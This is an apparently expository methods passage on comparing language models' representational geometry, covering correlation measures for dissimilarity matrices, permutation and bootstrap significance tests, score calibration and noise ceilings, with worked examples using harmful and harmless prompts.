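Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, found a case of extreme anisotropy while comparing 12 models, a base model and an instruct model from each of six families. Instruct models are trained further to follow instructions. Each model processed the same short passages about characters feeling one of 21 emotions, including "neutral". For each model, Jeong averaged the final-token activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and computed a matrix of cosines between every pair of the resulting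 vectors. The Spearman correlations between the models' matrices were as follows:

| Models compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Instruct models from the five families other than Gemma | 0.74–0.92 |
| Base and instruct versions within each of those five families | 0.92–0.99 |
| Gemma-3 1B instruct and the other five instruct models | 0.53–0.63 |
| Gemma-3 1B base and all eleven other models | 0.17–0.25 |

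The correlations for Gemma-3 1B base cluster around 0.21, and its correlation with its instruct version is only 0.19. Jeong measured anisotropy as the average cosine between activations for 20 unrelated neutral sentences. It was 0.997 in Gemma base and 0.982 in Gemma instruct, but between 0.49 and 0.86 in the other families. Jeong concludes that the low correlations for Gemma base reflect an unreliable measurement. Jeong recommends reporting anisotropy with every correlation and distrusting correlations when anisotropy is above about 0.95.

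That advice is sensible, but anisotropy may not fully explain the result. Subtracting the average over all emotions removes any component they share, so a large shared component can't be the explanation by itself. Rounding could still have damaged the activations before the subtraction. Jeong ran the models with 16-bit numbers, and Gemma base produced invalid values from about layer 12 onwards, though the emotion vectors came from layer 9. The paper also describes Gemma base as barely distinguishing between emotions, yet its cosines varied more from pair to pair than any other model's. That variation would be consistent with a few large directions dominating the vectors, and those directions might have little to do with emotion.

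Jeong's first correction subtracted a baseline from each matrix and divided by its spread. This can't help, because Spearman and Pearson correlations don't change when a matrix is shifted or rescaled by a positive factor. An effective correction has to act on the activations, for example by removing their dominant directions before computing cosines. Rerunning the model with 32-bit numbers would show whether rounding is the cause.

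The correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 among the other families may partly reflect what the passages had in common besides emotion, since all the models read the same ones. Jeong also computed emotion vectors from text that two of the models generated themselves, and compared the resulting matrices with the same models' matrices from the passages. The correlation was only 0.09 for Mistral 7B and 0.36 for Llama 3.1 8B. Changing eight settings of the generation method together, including the prompts, the number of samples and the layer, gave correlations of only 0.02 and 0.03. Each model's matrix from the passages was therefore far more similar to those of other models that had read the same passages than to its own matrix from a different procedure. This doesn't prove that the passages inflated the agreement, because reading about an emotion and expressing one may well involve different representations.

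Splitting the passages would help settle both questions. If the other families still agree when each model reads different passages, the passages can't explain their agreement. If Gemma base's matrices from two halves of the passages don't match each other, its correlation of 0.21 with other models is weak evidence of how it represents emotions. If they match closely, sampling noise doesn't explain the low correlation, and either Gemma base arranges emotions differently or something distorts both matrices in the same way.

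## Correlating two dissimilarity matrices, and where Spearman misleads

To compare two models' dissimilarity matrices, researchers reduce the two lists of distances to one measure of agreement, commonly the Spearman correlation. The original proposal for RSA used it, according to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021). More recently, *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), for example, uses it to compare how people and language models relate ten dimensions of meaning, which give 45 distances per matrix.

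### What ranks protect against

Ranks guard against the unknown ways in which brain imaging may stretch or compress distances. In language models, similar distortions come mostly from the researcher's own choices, such as whether to square the distances. In the earlier four-prompt example, squaring the distances lowers the Pearson correlation between the two models from 0.94 to 0.89 but leaves the Spearman correlation at 0.83.

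Ranks also limit the effect of outliers. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) studies a score based on the share of prompt triplets for which two models agree on which of two prompts is closer to the third. Corrupting one prompt out of 100 can change this share by at most three percentage points, because 97% of the triplets don't include that prompt. A Pearson correlation has no such limit, so if one prompt has enormous activations in both models, its distances can dominate the result.

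The choice between Pearson and Spearman often matters little. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) scored many brain regions with both, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99. Scores from CKA and Pearson correlated at 0.91. However, safety datasets can inflate all of these measures because their prompts usually fall into a few sharply different categories.

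### A correlation of 0.74 from one shared distinction

Suppose two models each process four harmful and four harmless prompts. Each model then has 28 pairwise distances, 12 between prompts of the same kind and 16 between a harmful prompt and a harmless one. Suppose also that in both models every same-kind distance is smaller than every mixed distance, but the order within each of these two sets of distances is random and unrelated between the models. The models then share only the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts.

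The expected Spearman correlation follows from the average ranks.

1. The ranks run from 1 to 28 and average 14.5.
2. The same-kind distances have ranks 1 to 12, which average 6.5. This is 8 below the overall average.
3. The mixed distances have ranks 13 to 28, which average 20.5. This is 6 above the overall average.
4. For each pair of prompts, multiply the two models' deviations from 14.5. Because the orders within each block are unrelated, the expected product is 8² = 64 for a same-kind pair and 6² = 36 for a mixed pair.
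5. Add up the products and divide by (28³ − 28)/12 = 1,827, which is the sum for two identical orders.

The result is

(12 × 64 + 16 × 36) / 1,827 = 1,344 / 1,827 ≈ 0.74.

The expected correlation is zero among the 12 same-kind distances alone, and also among the 16 mixed distances alone, because each distance's rank within its group in one model is unrelated to its rank in the other. Even if the order within each group in model B were the exact reverse of the order in model A, the overall correlation would still be 0.47 (861/1,827).

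Adding prompts doesn't solve the problem. With W same-kind distances, M mixed distances and N distances in total, the expected correlation is 3WM/(N² − 1), which approaches 0.75 for two large groups of equal size. In the four-prompt example, which has two groups of two, it is 0.69, not far below the observed 0.83.

The split between harmful and harmless prompts can inflate Pearson even more than Spearman. If the split explains the same share of the variance in both models' distances, the expected Pearson correlation equals that share, which approaches 1 when the two groups are far apart.

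The correlation of 0.74 supports the claim that both models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, a shared distinction that safety researchers hope to find. But it is no evidence that the models arrange different kinds of harm alike, or that they agree on which harmless requests look almost harmful. A significance test can't settle those questions, because it would only show that the agreement isn't due to chance.

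### Agreement at close range in real models

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) simulates a similar case with 20 points in five classes. The two representations had the same class centres, but the points were shuffled within each class. The Spearman correlation was 0.93 over all pairs and −0.16 among nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues point out that an exact match between two geometries guarantees the same neighbours, but this simulation shows that a close match doesn't.

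They then compared 16 language models on ordinary web text. The Spearman correlation over all pairs of texts averaged about 0.53. To measure agreement at close range, they kept the original ranks but counted only pairs in which one text was among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one model. The correlation was about 0.10 when each text's neighbourhood covered 0.5% of the dataset, and about 0.31 when it covered 20%.

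Part of this drop may come from the selection, which excludes pairs that are far apart in both models. This removes many of the pairs on which the models agree, which lowers the correlation.

Wu and Khosla also selected sentences by content, which avoids this problem. Each group contained 50 sentences that shared one property, and the comparison used only distances within the group.

| Sentences compared | Spearman correlation |
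|---|---|
| Unrelated anchor sentences | 0.48 |
| Same task or correct answer | 0.52 |
| Same meaning, different wording | 0.50 |
| Same discourse context | 0.46 |
| Same relations, different entities | 0.44 |
| Same syntax, different content | 0.33 |

Agreement within most groups was about as high as agreement across unrelated sentences. Real models therefore share more than broad categories, and the eight-prompt example is a worst case. But an overall correlation doesn't show how close a particular dataset comes to that worst case.

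Some fine distinctions hardly affect the correlation. In another test, Wu and Khosla correlated one model's distances between original sentences with the other model's distances from those sentences to altered versions. Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" made almost no difference to the correlation, but changes to negation, such as replacing "Nobody is riding" with "A person is riding", lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. A high correlation on a deception dataset would therefore be weak evidence that two models represent who deceived whom in the same way.

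### Neighbours without distances

Categories can also inflate nearest-neighbour overlap. In the example with eight prompts, each prompt's three nearest neighbours are the other members of its group in both models, so the overlap with k = 3 is 1 even though the models share no structure within the groups. With k = 1, the expected overlap is only 1/3. The overlap can measure something beyond the categories only if k is smaller than the number of other prompts in a category.

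The overlap also doesn't measure how far away the shared neighbours are or which of them is closest. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, includes a variant that accounts for their order.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the distances matter. It compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on captions and matching images, and gave each shared neighbour less credit the more its distance differed between the models. When a 1% difference removed almost two-thirds of the credit, the chance-corrected score fell to about 6% of its original value. The tendency of larger models to agree more also faded as the rule became stricter, which is more informative because such a strict rule makes a large fall in the score inevitable.

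The same was true of a global measure, the overlap between the two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, much more than on the distances between them. This gives some support to rank-based measures, because nearest neighbours and the spanning tree depend only on the order of the distances. Two models could agree on them completely even if one model's distances were stretched relative to the other's.

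### Matrices with ties

Researchers also use dissimilarity matrices to test simple hypotheses. If a model distinguished only harmful from harmless prompts, its matrix would have one value for every pair of the same kind and a larger value for every mixed pair. Spearman correlation gives such a matrix too high a score because it has many ties.

In the example with eight prompts, this category matrix has a Spearman correlation of √(1,344/1,827), or 0.86, with either model's distances. A more detailed hypothesis might predict the same split and also an order for the distances within each block. It would score 0.74 on average if the predicted order were random and 1 if it were perfect. To score above 0.86, its predictions within the blocks must correlate with the model's distances at more than about 0.46. A detailed hypothesis that is partly right can therefore score lower than one that predicts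 no order within the blocks.

This happens because Spearman divides by the spread of the ranks, and ties reduce that spread. Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's tau-a instead. It scores each pair of distances 1 if both matrices put the two in the same order, -1 if they put them in opposite orders, and 0 if either matrix has a tie, then averages the scores over all pairs. The 28 distances form 378 pairs, of which 192 consist of a same-kind distance and a mixed one, so the category matrix scores 192/378, or 0.51. A detailed matrix with random predictions within the blocks also scores 0.51 on average, and any correct information raises its score.

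Kendall's tau-b, a related coefficient, has the same flaw as Spearman because it divides by a smaller number when there are ties. Nili and colleagues warn that MATLAB's standard function for Kendall's tau computes tau-b.

Tau-a is slow to compute for large matrices, so Schütt and colleagues prefer a version of Spearman called ρₐ. It is the average Spearman correlation over all the ways of breaking the ties at random. There is no need to try them all. If x and y are the two lists of ranks, with average ranks for ties, and n is the number of distances, then

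ρₐ = 12 Σxy / (n³ − n) − 3(n + 1)/(n − 1).

For the category matrix, ρₐ is 0.74, the same as the average score for random guesses within the blocks.

Measured distances rarely tie, so Spearman and ρₐ are nearly always identical when both matrices come from models. The difference matters for control matrices, which can have ties. In the four-prompt example, the word-overlap matrix has ties, and its correlation with model A is 0.93 with Spearman and 0.86 with ρₐ. The lower value is still slightly above the correlation of 0.83 between the two models.

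### The lost zero

Ranks also don't show whether a model distinguishes two concepts at all. Suppose two models have these noise-free squared distances between concept averages.

| Pair | Squared distance in A | Squared distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| harm, refusal | 0 | 50 |
| harm, deception | 20 | 70 |
| refusal, deception | 20 | 70 |

The difference between the mean activations for harm and refusal is zero in model A, while model B clearly separates the two. The Spearman and Pearson correlations are still both 1, because each distance in B is the corresponding distance in A plus 50, which leaves the order unchanged.

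The cosine between the two lists is 0.89. It keeps the zero point because it does not subtract the lists' averages first. In a simulation by Diedrichsen and colleagues, two hypotheses predicted the same categories but different ratios of within-category to between-category distances. Correlations identified the right hypothesis only half the time, no better than guessing, and only the cosine distinguished them.

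This works only with crossvalidated distances, because noise makes even identical concepts look different when ordinary distances are used. A cosine of 0.89 could also be mistaken for good agreement, so the best way to support a claim that both models distinguish harm from refusal is to report the distance between the two concepts in each model.

### Unequal and correlated errors

An error in one concept's average activation affects every distance to that concept. If the average for deception is wrong, so are the distances from deception to harm and to refusal. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that, with equal and independent noise and no true differences, the errors of two distances that share a concept correlate at 0.25. The two differences in activation share one of their two sources of error, so they correlate at 0.5. Squaring normally distributed differences squares their correlation,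 and the distances therefore correlate at 0.25.

The measures discussed so far treat every distance as independent evidence, so they count the same error several times. Diedrichsen and colleagues propose a whitened cosine that corrects for this. Let d_A and d_B be the two lists of squared distances, and let V describe how their errors vary together. The whitened cosine is

d_Aᵀ V⁻¹ d_B / √((d_Aᵀ V⁻¹ d_A)(d_Bᵀ V⁻¹ d_B)).

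Without V⁻¹, this is the ordinary cosine. V⁻¹ gives less weight to patterns that noise easily produces. The noisiest pattern is all the distances rising or falling together. With 40 concepts, its variance is 40 times that of most other patterns.

V can also account for unequal numbers of prompts. If all the prompts are equally varied, the noise variance of a distance is proportional to (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)², where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of prompts for the two concepts. In the earlier example, with 8 prompts for deception and 1,000 each for harm and refusal, the noise variance is about 4,000 times as large for the distance between deception and harm as for the distance between harm and refusal. This calculation treats the true distances as zero. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend this simplification because the full version is slow and difficult to estimate.

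They report that, in earlier simulations, ignoring the dependence between distances reduced the number of correct decisions by 3–12% compared with a method that takes it into account. In simulations based on recordings from mice, Schütt and colleagues found that whitening helped on average but made some brain areas harder to identify. Whitening also can't remove errors that two language models share because they were given the same prompts.

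CKA, described earlier as a corrected cosine between ordinary distances, is the whitened cosine with V calculated for equal, independent noise. It therefore doesn't correct for unequal numbers of prompts.

Both measures tend to be high, because they are zero only when every pair with a positive distance in one matrix has a distance of zero in the other. Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest comparing the score with that of a matrix in which all conditions are equally far apart. On the four prompts, such a matrix has a CKA of 0.69 with model A and 0.63 with model B. The CKA of 0.96 between the models is therefore less impressive than it looks, but still well above both baselines.

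### Choosing a measure

Each measure suits a different claim about geometry.

| Measure | What it ignores | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | overall scale and any constant added to all distances | Differences between distances are proportional in both models. |
| Cosine, with crossvalidated distances | overall scale | Both models distinguish the same concepts, in similar proportions. |
| Spearman | everything except the order of the distances | Both models put pairs of prompts or concepts in the same order. |
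| Tau-a or ρₐ | everything except the order, with no credit for ties | A detailed hypothesis about refusal types explains a model better than a simple split does. |
| Whitened cosine, with crossvalidated distances | overall scale, and much of the variation that noise would produce | The proportions match even though some concepts have few prompts. |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | distances to all but the k nearest, and the order among those | Both models group a harmful request with the same similar requests. |

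### Reporting categories separately

None of these measures removes the category problem, so researchers should report agreement within and between categories separately. For harmful and harmless prompts, this means calculating one correlation for distances among harmful prompts, one for distances among harmless prompts, and one for distances between the two groups. The study of monkeys and people similarly reported results for animate and inanimate objects separately.

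Computing one correlation over both same-kind blocks brings the problem back. Suppose the harmful prompts are more varied than the harmless ones, so that in both models all six distances among harmful prompts are larger than all six among harmless prompts. Even if the order within each block is random, the expected Spearman correlation over these 12 distances is 0.76. Averaging separate correlations for the two blocks avoids this.

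The mixed block shows whether the models agree on which harmful and harmless prompts resemble each other, such as a question about killing a person and one about killing a Python process. It can't show how well either model separates the two groups. A simple measure of separation is how often, within each model, the distance between a harmful and a harmless prompt is larger than the distance between two prompts of the same kind.

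With more than two categories, researchers can also average the distances between each pair of categories and correlate those averages between two models. The 11 types of refusal give 55 averages, and correlating them tests whether the models arrange the types alike. Correlations within each type then test whether the models also arrange individual requests alike. Each type needs enough prompts for this, because four prompts give only six distances, while 20 give 190.

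## Testing significance when the distances depend on one another

Two unrelated models usually show some correlation between their distances by chance. A significance test calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least as high as the observed one. The standard test for a correlation assumes independent observations, but distances depend on one another because each prompt is used in several of them. With n prompts there are n(n − 1)/2 distances, and each prompt is used in n − 1 of them. Eight prompts give 28 distances, so one unusual prompt affects seven, or a quarter.

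Ignoring the dependence between distances can make weak evidence look overwhelming. In the earlier example with four harmful and four harmless prompts, two models that shared only the distinction between the groups had an expected correlation of 0.74. The standard test treats the 28 distances as independent and gives this correlation a p-value of about 0.00001. There are 35 ways to divide eight prompts into two groups of four, so two models that each grouped the prompts at random would produce the same division with probability 1/35, or 0.029, which is about 3,000 times the p-value.

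### Shuffling prompts instead of distances

Nathan Mantel proposed a solution, a permutation test, in a 1967 paper on detecting clusters of cancer cases in space and time. Guillot and Rousset describe his procedure in *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011). For two language models, it has five steps.

1. Correlate the two dissimilarity matrices.
2. Shuffle which prompt is which in model B, by putting the rows and the columns of its matrix into the same new random order.
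3. Correlate model A's matrix with the shuffled one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Calculate p = (1 + b)/(1 + K), where K is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the observed one.

The added 1 counts the observed order as one of the possible orders, so p can never be zero.

Reordering the rows and columns of model B's distance matrix together changes only the prompt labels. This preserves model B's geometry, including any groups, and distances that shared a prompt still share one. Shuffling the distances individually would break these links and bring back the false assumption that the distances are independent.

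The four prompts in the lock, signature, bread and tyre example have only 24 possible orders, so every relabelling can be checked. Eight orders keep the two refused prompts paired and the two answered prompts paired, and these give correlations between 0.43 and 0.89. The other 16 give correlations of at most 0.1. Four of the 24 orders, including the original, give a correlation at least as high as the observed 0.83, so p is 4/24, or 0.17. Shuffling the six distances individually instead of relabelling the prompts gives 720 orders, of which 21 reach 0.83, so p would be 0.03 and the result would wrongly appear significant.

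With eight prompts, 1,152 of the 40,320 relabellings keep the two groups intact, which is again one in 35. If the models share only the grouping, swapping one prompt from each group lowers the expected correlation from 0.74 to 0.09, and swapping two from each lowers it to −0.12. Nearly all the relabellings that reach 0.74 therefore keep the groups intact. The p-value is about 0.014 if half of the intact relabellings reach the observed correlation, and about 0.029 if all of them do.

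### How many conditions a test needs

The number of relabellings limits how small p can be, even when two models agree perfectly.

| Conditions | Distances | Relabellings | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 0.0083 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 0.0014 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | 0.0002 |

A study with one condition each for deception, harm and refusal can't reach significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, however many prompts it averages for each concept. A study with four conditions can reach it only if no relabelling of the conditions gives as strong a match as the original labels. Nili and colleagues recommend at least seven conditions, and their software requires 20 because nobody had validated the procedure for very small numbers.

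Comparing several models requires a stricter threshold. Six models form 15 pairs, so the simplest correction for multiple tests (Bonferroni) divides the 0.05 threshold by 15, to 0.0033. A test with five conditions can't produce a p-value that low. The number of shuffles also limits the p-value, which can't be below 1/(K + 1) with K shuffles. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* used 1,000 shuffles, which is plenty for a single test at 0.05 but too few for a threshold of 0.0001.

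### What a significant correlation supports

A significant result is evidence against the hypothesis that the two matrices are unrelated, but it doesn't show why they are related. Both models could be separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, or merely grouping prompts that share wording.

Schütt and colleagues observe that correlations between dissimilarity matrices tend to be positive even for very different representations, because physically similar inputs tend to be similar in all of them. Nili and colleagues therefore call it "a very low bar" for a model to explain some of a brain region's geometry. In their simulated data, all but one of the candidate models correlated significantly with the brain region, even though several had very small correlations.

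Significance is easy to reach with artificial networks too. When Gröger and colleagues compared language models with vision models, all 204 pairs were significant at 0.05. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the smallest possible with the 500 shuffles they used. Because every pair passed, the test can't show which pairs are more alike.

A high p-value is equally hard to interpret when there are few conditions. The correlation of 0.83 on four prompts has a p-value of 0.17, but the test would miss most real relations with so few prompts, so this result is not evidence that the two models are unrelated.

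### Shuffling within categories

To test whether two models share anything beyond the harmful–harmless split, a researcher can shuffle harmful prompts only with other harmful prompts, and harmless prompts only with other harmless ones. With four prompts in each group, this allows 4! × 4! = 576 relabellings. All of them preserve the split, so the split raises the shuffled correlations as much as it raises the observed one. If the models share nothing else, the shuffled correlations average 0.74, and an observed correlation of 0.74 has a p-value of about 0.5.

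The lock, signature, bread and tyre prompts allow only four such relabellings, so p could not have been lower than 0.25. Two of the four reach 0.83, which makes p 0.5. The example therefore provides no evidence that the two models agree on anything beyond which prompts they refuse.

The same restriction can control for a confound. If commands and statements differ in both models, shuffling commands only with commands keeps that difference in every shuffled matrix. With several refusal types, a researcher can shuffle requests within each type, or average each type's requests and shuffle the types.

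The permutation test assumes that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that if the two models' representations were unrelated, any pairing of A's prompts with B's would have been equally likely. Prompts written from one template violate this assumption because they stay close together in both models whatever concept they express. Gröger and colleagues recommend preserving such groups by shuffling prompts only within a group or by shuffling whole groups. Shuffling whole groups can drastically reduce the effective sample. Forty prompts, ten from each of four templates, can be shuffled in only 24 ways, the same number as four single prompts.

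### Why partial correlations don't solve the problem

Guillot and Rousset showed that the partial Mantel test, another way to handle wording, often fails. Here, it would mean applying the permutation test to the partial correlation between the two models' distances given word overlap. Ecologists have long used the test to study whether, for example, genetic differences between populations follow differences in climate after accounting for geographical distance.

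One simulation used two independent variables at 50 sites. Each variable changed smoothly across the map, so nearby sites had similar values. A valid test at the 5% level should find a relation in 5% of such datasets. When the smoothness extended over long distances, the ordinary and the partial test found a relation in 25–40% of them. Increasing the number of sites to 200 raised the rate to as much as 55%. In a more realistic simulation, with real elevations at 196 sites in Cameroon and an independently simulated second variable, the partial test falsely found a relation 27.5% of the time.

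The error comes from shuffling the sites. Two independent smooth maps can resemble each other by accident over large regions, so their correlation varies widely. Shuffling turns one map into a random scatter, which rarely resembles a smooth map. The shuffled correlations are therefore bunched too tightly around zero, and an ordinary coincidence looks extreme. The partial test, which subtracts the effect of geographical distance, barely helps because its regression removes only a straight-line relation and leaves most of the smoothness. It did work when each variable rose or fell steadily across the map.

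Topic and phrasing affect distances between prompts much as geography affects distances between sites. Two models may each represent similarly worded prompts in similar ways, and a linear regression on word overlap may capture only part of this effect. In that case, a significant partial correlation is weak evidence that the models share more than a response to wording.

The ordinary test is more reliable than these numbers may suggest. A later study from the University of Geneva, *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods* (2023), found no excess of false positives when only one of two correlated variables was smooth. When more than one was smooth, a stricter significance threshold reduced the excess. But two language models given the same prompts will usually both respond to topic and phrasing, so balanced prompts and restricted shuffles are safer than a partial correlation.

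### Generalising to new prompts and new models

A permutation test can't show how precise a correlation is. It also can't test whether model A agrees better with model B than with model C, because shuffling simulates two unrelated matrices, while the hypothesis to test is that A agrees equally well with both. For both purposes, researchers use a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much a result would vary in new samples.

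To bootstrap over prompts, a researcher draws n prompts at random from the original n, with replacement, and recalculates the correlation. One draw from the four-prompt example might be lock, lock, bread and tyre. The distance between the two copies of the lock prompt is zero in both models. Including it would inflate the correlation, so the researcher leaves it out and uses the other five distances. The variance of the correlation over thousands of draws estimates how much it would vary with new prompts.

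Neuroscientists also want their conclusions to hold for new people or animals, so they resample subjects as well as conditions. Schütt and colleagues found that resampling both at once overestimates the variance. The true variance is the sum of a part due to subjects, a part due to conditions, and a part due to measurement noise, which includes any interaction between subjects and conditions. Resampling only subjects already includes the noise, and so does resampling only conditions. Resampling both counts the noise three times. The correction is

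corrected variance = 2 × (V_subjects + V_conditions) − V_both,

where each V is the variance from the corresponding bootstrap. For example, if subjects contribute 4, conditions 9 and noise 3, the true variance is 16. The three bootstraps give 7, 12 and 22, and 2 × (7 + 12) − 22 is 16. Small samples need additional factors, which the team's software includes.

Their simulations show how resampling only subjects inflates false positives. They created two hypotheses that predicted the geometry of 1,000 conditions equally well, then simulated experiments with a small sample of those conditions. When tests accounted only for variation between subjects, the false positive rate rose as subjects were added, reaching 60% with 40 subjects. One hypothesis always fits a small sample of conditions slightly better by chance, and with enough subjects the test reliably detects that difference. Tests that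 also resampled conditions kept the false positive rate below 5%.

In further simulations, the team generated artificial brain scans from one layer of an image classifier and tried to identify that layer from the scans. With the corrected bootstrap, a wrong layer significantly outperformed the right one in only 0.3% of cases, though the layers were fairly easy to tell apart. The variance estimates were accurate with at least about 20 subjects and 40 conditions. With fewer conditions, the bootstrap overestimated the variance, which makes a test too cautious. With very few subjects, the uncorrected bootstrap underestimated it, which makes a test too lenient.

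In studies of language models, the models are the subjects, so testing 40 models on the same 20 deception prompts gives a precise answer about those prompts but can't establish a claim about deception in general.

### Models from one family are not independent subjects

Unlike most volunteers in a brain study, language models are often related to one another. An instruct model starts from the weights of its base model, and models of different sizes in one family usually share training data and methods. In Jeong's study of emotion representations, base and instruct versions of the same model usually agreed more closely than models from different families.

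Suppose a study has twelve models, a base and an instruct version of each of six, and the results within each pair correlate at 0.9. The variance of the average is then 1.9 times what it would be for twelve independent models, so the study has about as much information as six independent models would give. Nili and colleagues' software runs its test across subjects by default when there are 12 or more, and a researcher who entered these twelve models as subjects would get p-values that are too small. Using every pair of models as the sample would be even worse, because twelve models form 66 pairs and each model belongs to 11 of them, so the pairs depend on one another exactly as distances do.

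Resampling whole families would account for this dependence, but it requires many families. Few studies have close to 20, the number of subjects at which Schütt and colleagues' estimates became accurate. Families also aren't independent of one another, because developers train on much of the same public text. It's usually more honest to treat the models as fixed, resample only the prompts, and limit the conclusion to the models tested.

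Relatedness also affects tests that use distances between models. To test whether models with similar representations refuse similar prompts, a researcher might correlate a model-by-model matrix of distances between representations with a matrix of differences in refusals. Models from the same family will be alike in both respects. Guillot and Rousset warn that common descent among species inflates the significance of Mantel tests, as geography does, and common descent among models should have the same effect.

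### Scores that rise with width and with the number of layers

Shuffling can also correct the similarity score itself. This correction matters when comparing models of different sizes, because Gröger and colleagues found that two features of larger models raise some scores even when the representations are unrelated.

Width can inflate CKA even when two representations are unrelated. When activations contain many more numbers than there are prompts, random activations are all nearly perpendicular to one another and about equally far apart. Any two such representations therefore have a high CKA, since their tables of inner products are nearly the same. If all the numbers are independent and have equal variance, the CKA between two unrelated representations of width d on n prompts is about d/(n + d). With a width of 4,096, that is 0.98 for 100 prompts and 0.80 for 1,024. Real activations vary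 mostly along far fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but it still depends on the model and the prompt set. Width also inflates CKA between representations that do share something. Gröger and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of prompts and a simple kind of shared signal, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the signal is.

Nearest-neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1), regardless of the representations' width. That is about 0.01 for k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 prompts, but 0.43 for k = 3 and n = 8. Spearman correlations between dissimilarity matrices stayed near zero for unrelated representations at every width tested, so RSA's chance level is also largely unaffected by width.

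Searching for the best-matching layers also inflates the result, whichever similarity score is used. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Models with 32 and 48 layers have 1,536 pairs to compare. If the chance correlation for each pair averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 1,536 independent ones would average about 0.34. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers.

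Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems with one procedure. They shuffle the prompts at least 200 times, calculate the score after each shuffle, and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (maximum score − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed CKA of 0.96 with a threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.60, while an observed 0.50 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.44. The two results are much closer than their raw scores suggest.

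When the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the researcher has to search all the pairs again after each shuffle. Each shuffle applies the same new order of prompts to every layer of model B. The threshold then comes from the highest score in each shuffle. In simulations with unrelated models of 2 to 128 layers, scores calibrated this way didn't rise with depth. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still inflated the scores somewhat.

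The team applied this to the platonic representation hypothesis, using 1,024 images with matching texts, 12 language models and 17 vision models. The hypothesis predicts that more capable language models agree more with vision models. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
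| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (four vision models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Much of the apparent convergence in the global scores therefore came from larger models being wider and deeper. Unbiased CKA already corrects for width, so its fall to zero probably reflects the search over layers. The trend in neighbour overlap remained, and the same contrast between global scores and neighbour overlap appeared with videos instead of images.

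These correlations are less certain than 204 pairs of models would suggest, because the capability values come from only 12 language models in three families. The 0.45 for linear CKA is also consistent with some global convergence. Since every pair joins a language model with a vision model, the results don't measure how much two language models share. A study of refusal would have to run the calibration on its own models and prompts.

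Calibration removes only the agreement that remains when prompts are matched at random. It doesn't remove agreement that comes from shared wording or from a shared split between harmful and harmless prompts. Calculating the threshold from shuffles within each category also removes the agreement due to the split. In the eight-prompt example, the average correlation across those shuffles is 0.74. The threshold is higher than that, so a correlation of 0.74 gets a calibrated score of zero.

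## Setting a noise ceiling and a floor

Interpreting a correlation between two models' dissimilarity matrices requires a noise ceiling, which is the highest agreement that unreliable measurements allow, and a floor, which is the agreement that remains when the shared concept is absent. Suppose the correlation is 0.55. If each matrix changes a lot whenever the researcher draws new prompts, even two identical representations might not score above 0.55. If the matrices hardly change, 0.55 means that the models arrange the concepts quite differently.

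### The ceiling in neuroscience

Nili and colleagues define the ceiling as the correlation that the true model of a brain region would reach, given the noise in the data. Because the true model is unknown, they estimate this correlation from the subjects' matrices.

- For the upper bound, they correlate each subject's matrix with the average over all subjects and average the results. No other matrix can correlate better with the subjects on average, so this is a hard limit.
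- For the lower bound, they correlate each subject's matrix with the average over the other subjects only. This tends to be too low, because an average over a limited number of people is itself noisy.

Suppose that n subjects share one geometry, have independent noise, and have matrices that correlate pairwise at r. The shared geometry then correlates at √r with each subject's matrix, and this is the true noise ceiling. Its upper bound is √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n), and its lower bound is r√((n − 1)/(1 + (n − 2)r)). With ten subjects and an r of 0.25, the true ceiling is 0.5, and the bounds are 0.57 and 0.43.

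The upper bound is too high because the average includes each subject's own noise. If the data from n subjects are pure noise, r is 0 but the upper bound is still 1/√n. Tan and Deng analysed 61 people, for whom 1/√n is 0.128. In the interval before each street scene appeared, when the EEG could not reflect the scene, their upper bound averaged 0.128 and their lower bound 0.000. They therefore used the lower bound as the ceiling for judging models. Their best vision model's correlation with the participants was 0.098, which is 51% of the lower bound of 0.193.

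The bias matters more when language models replace subjects, because studies compare few models. With four models, the upper bound is 0.5 even when the data are pure noise.

### Correcting for unreliable matrices

A comparison of two models has no group to average over, so the researcher estimates the reliability of each matrix instead. Reliability is the correlation between two matrices that come from the same model but from independent data. If each matrix is the true one plus independent error, then

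observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_A r_B),

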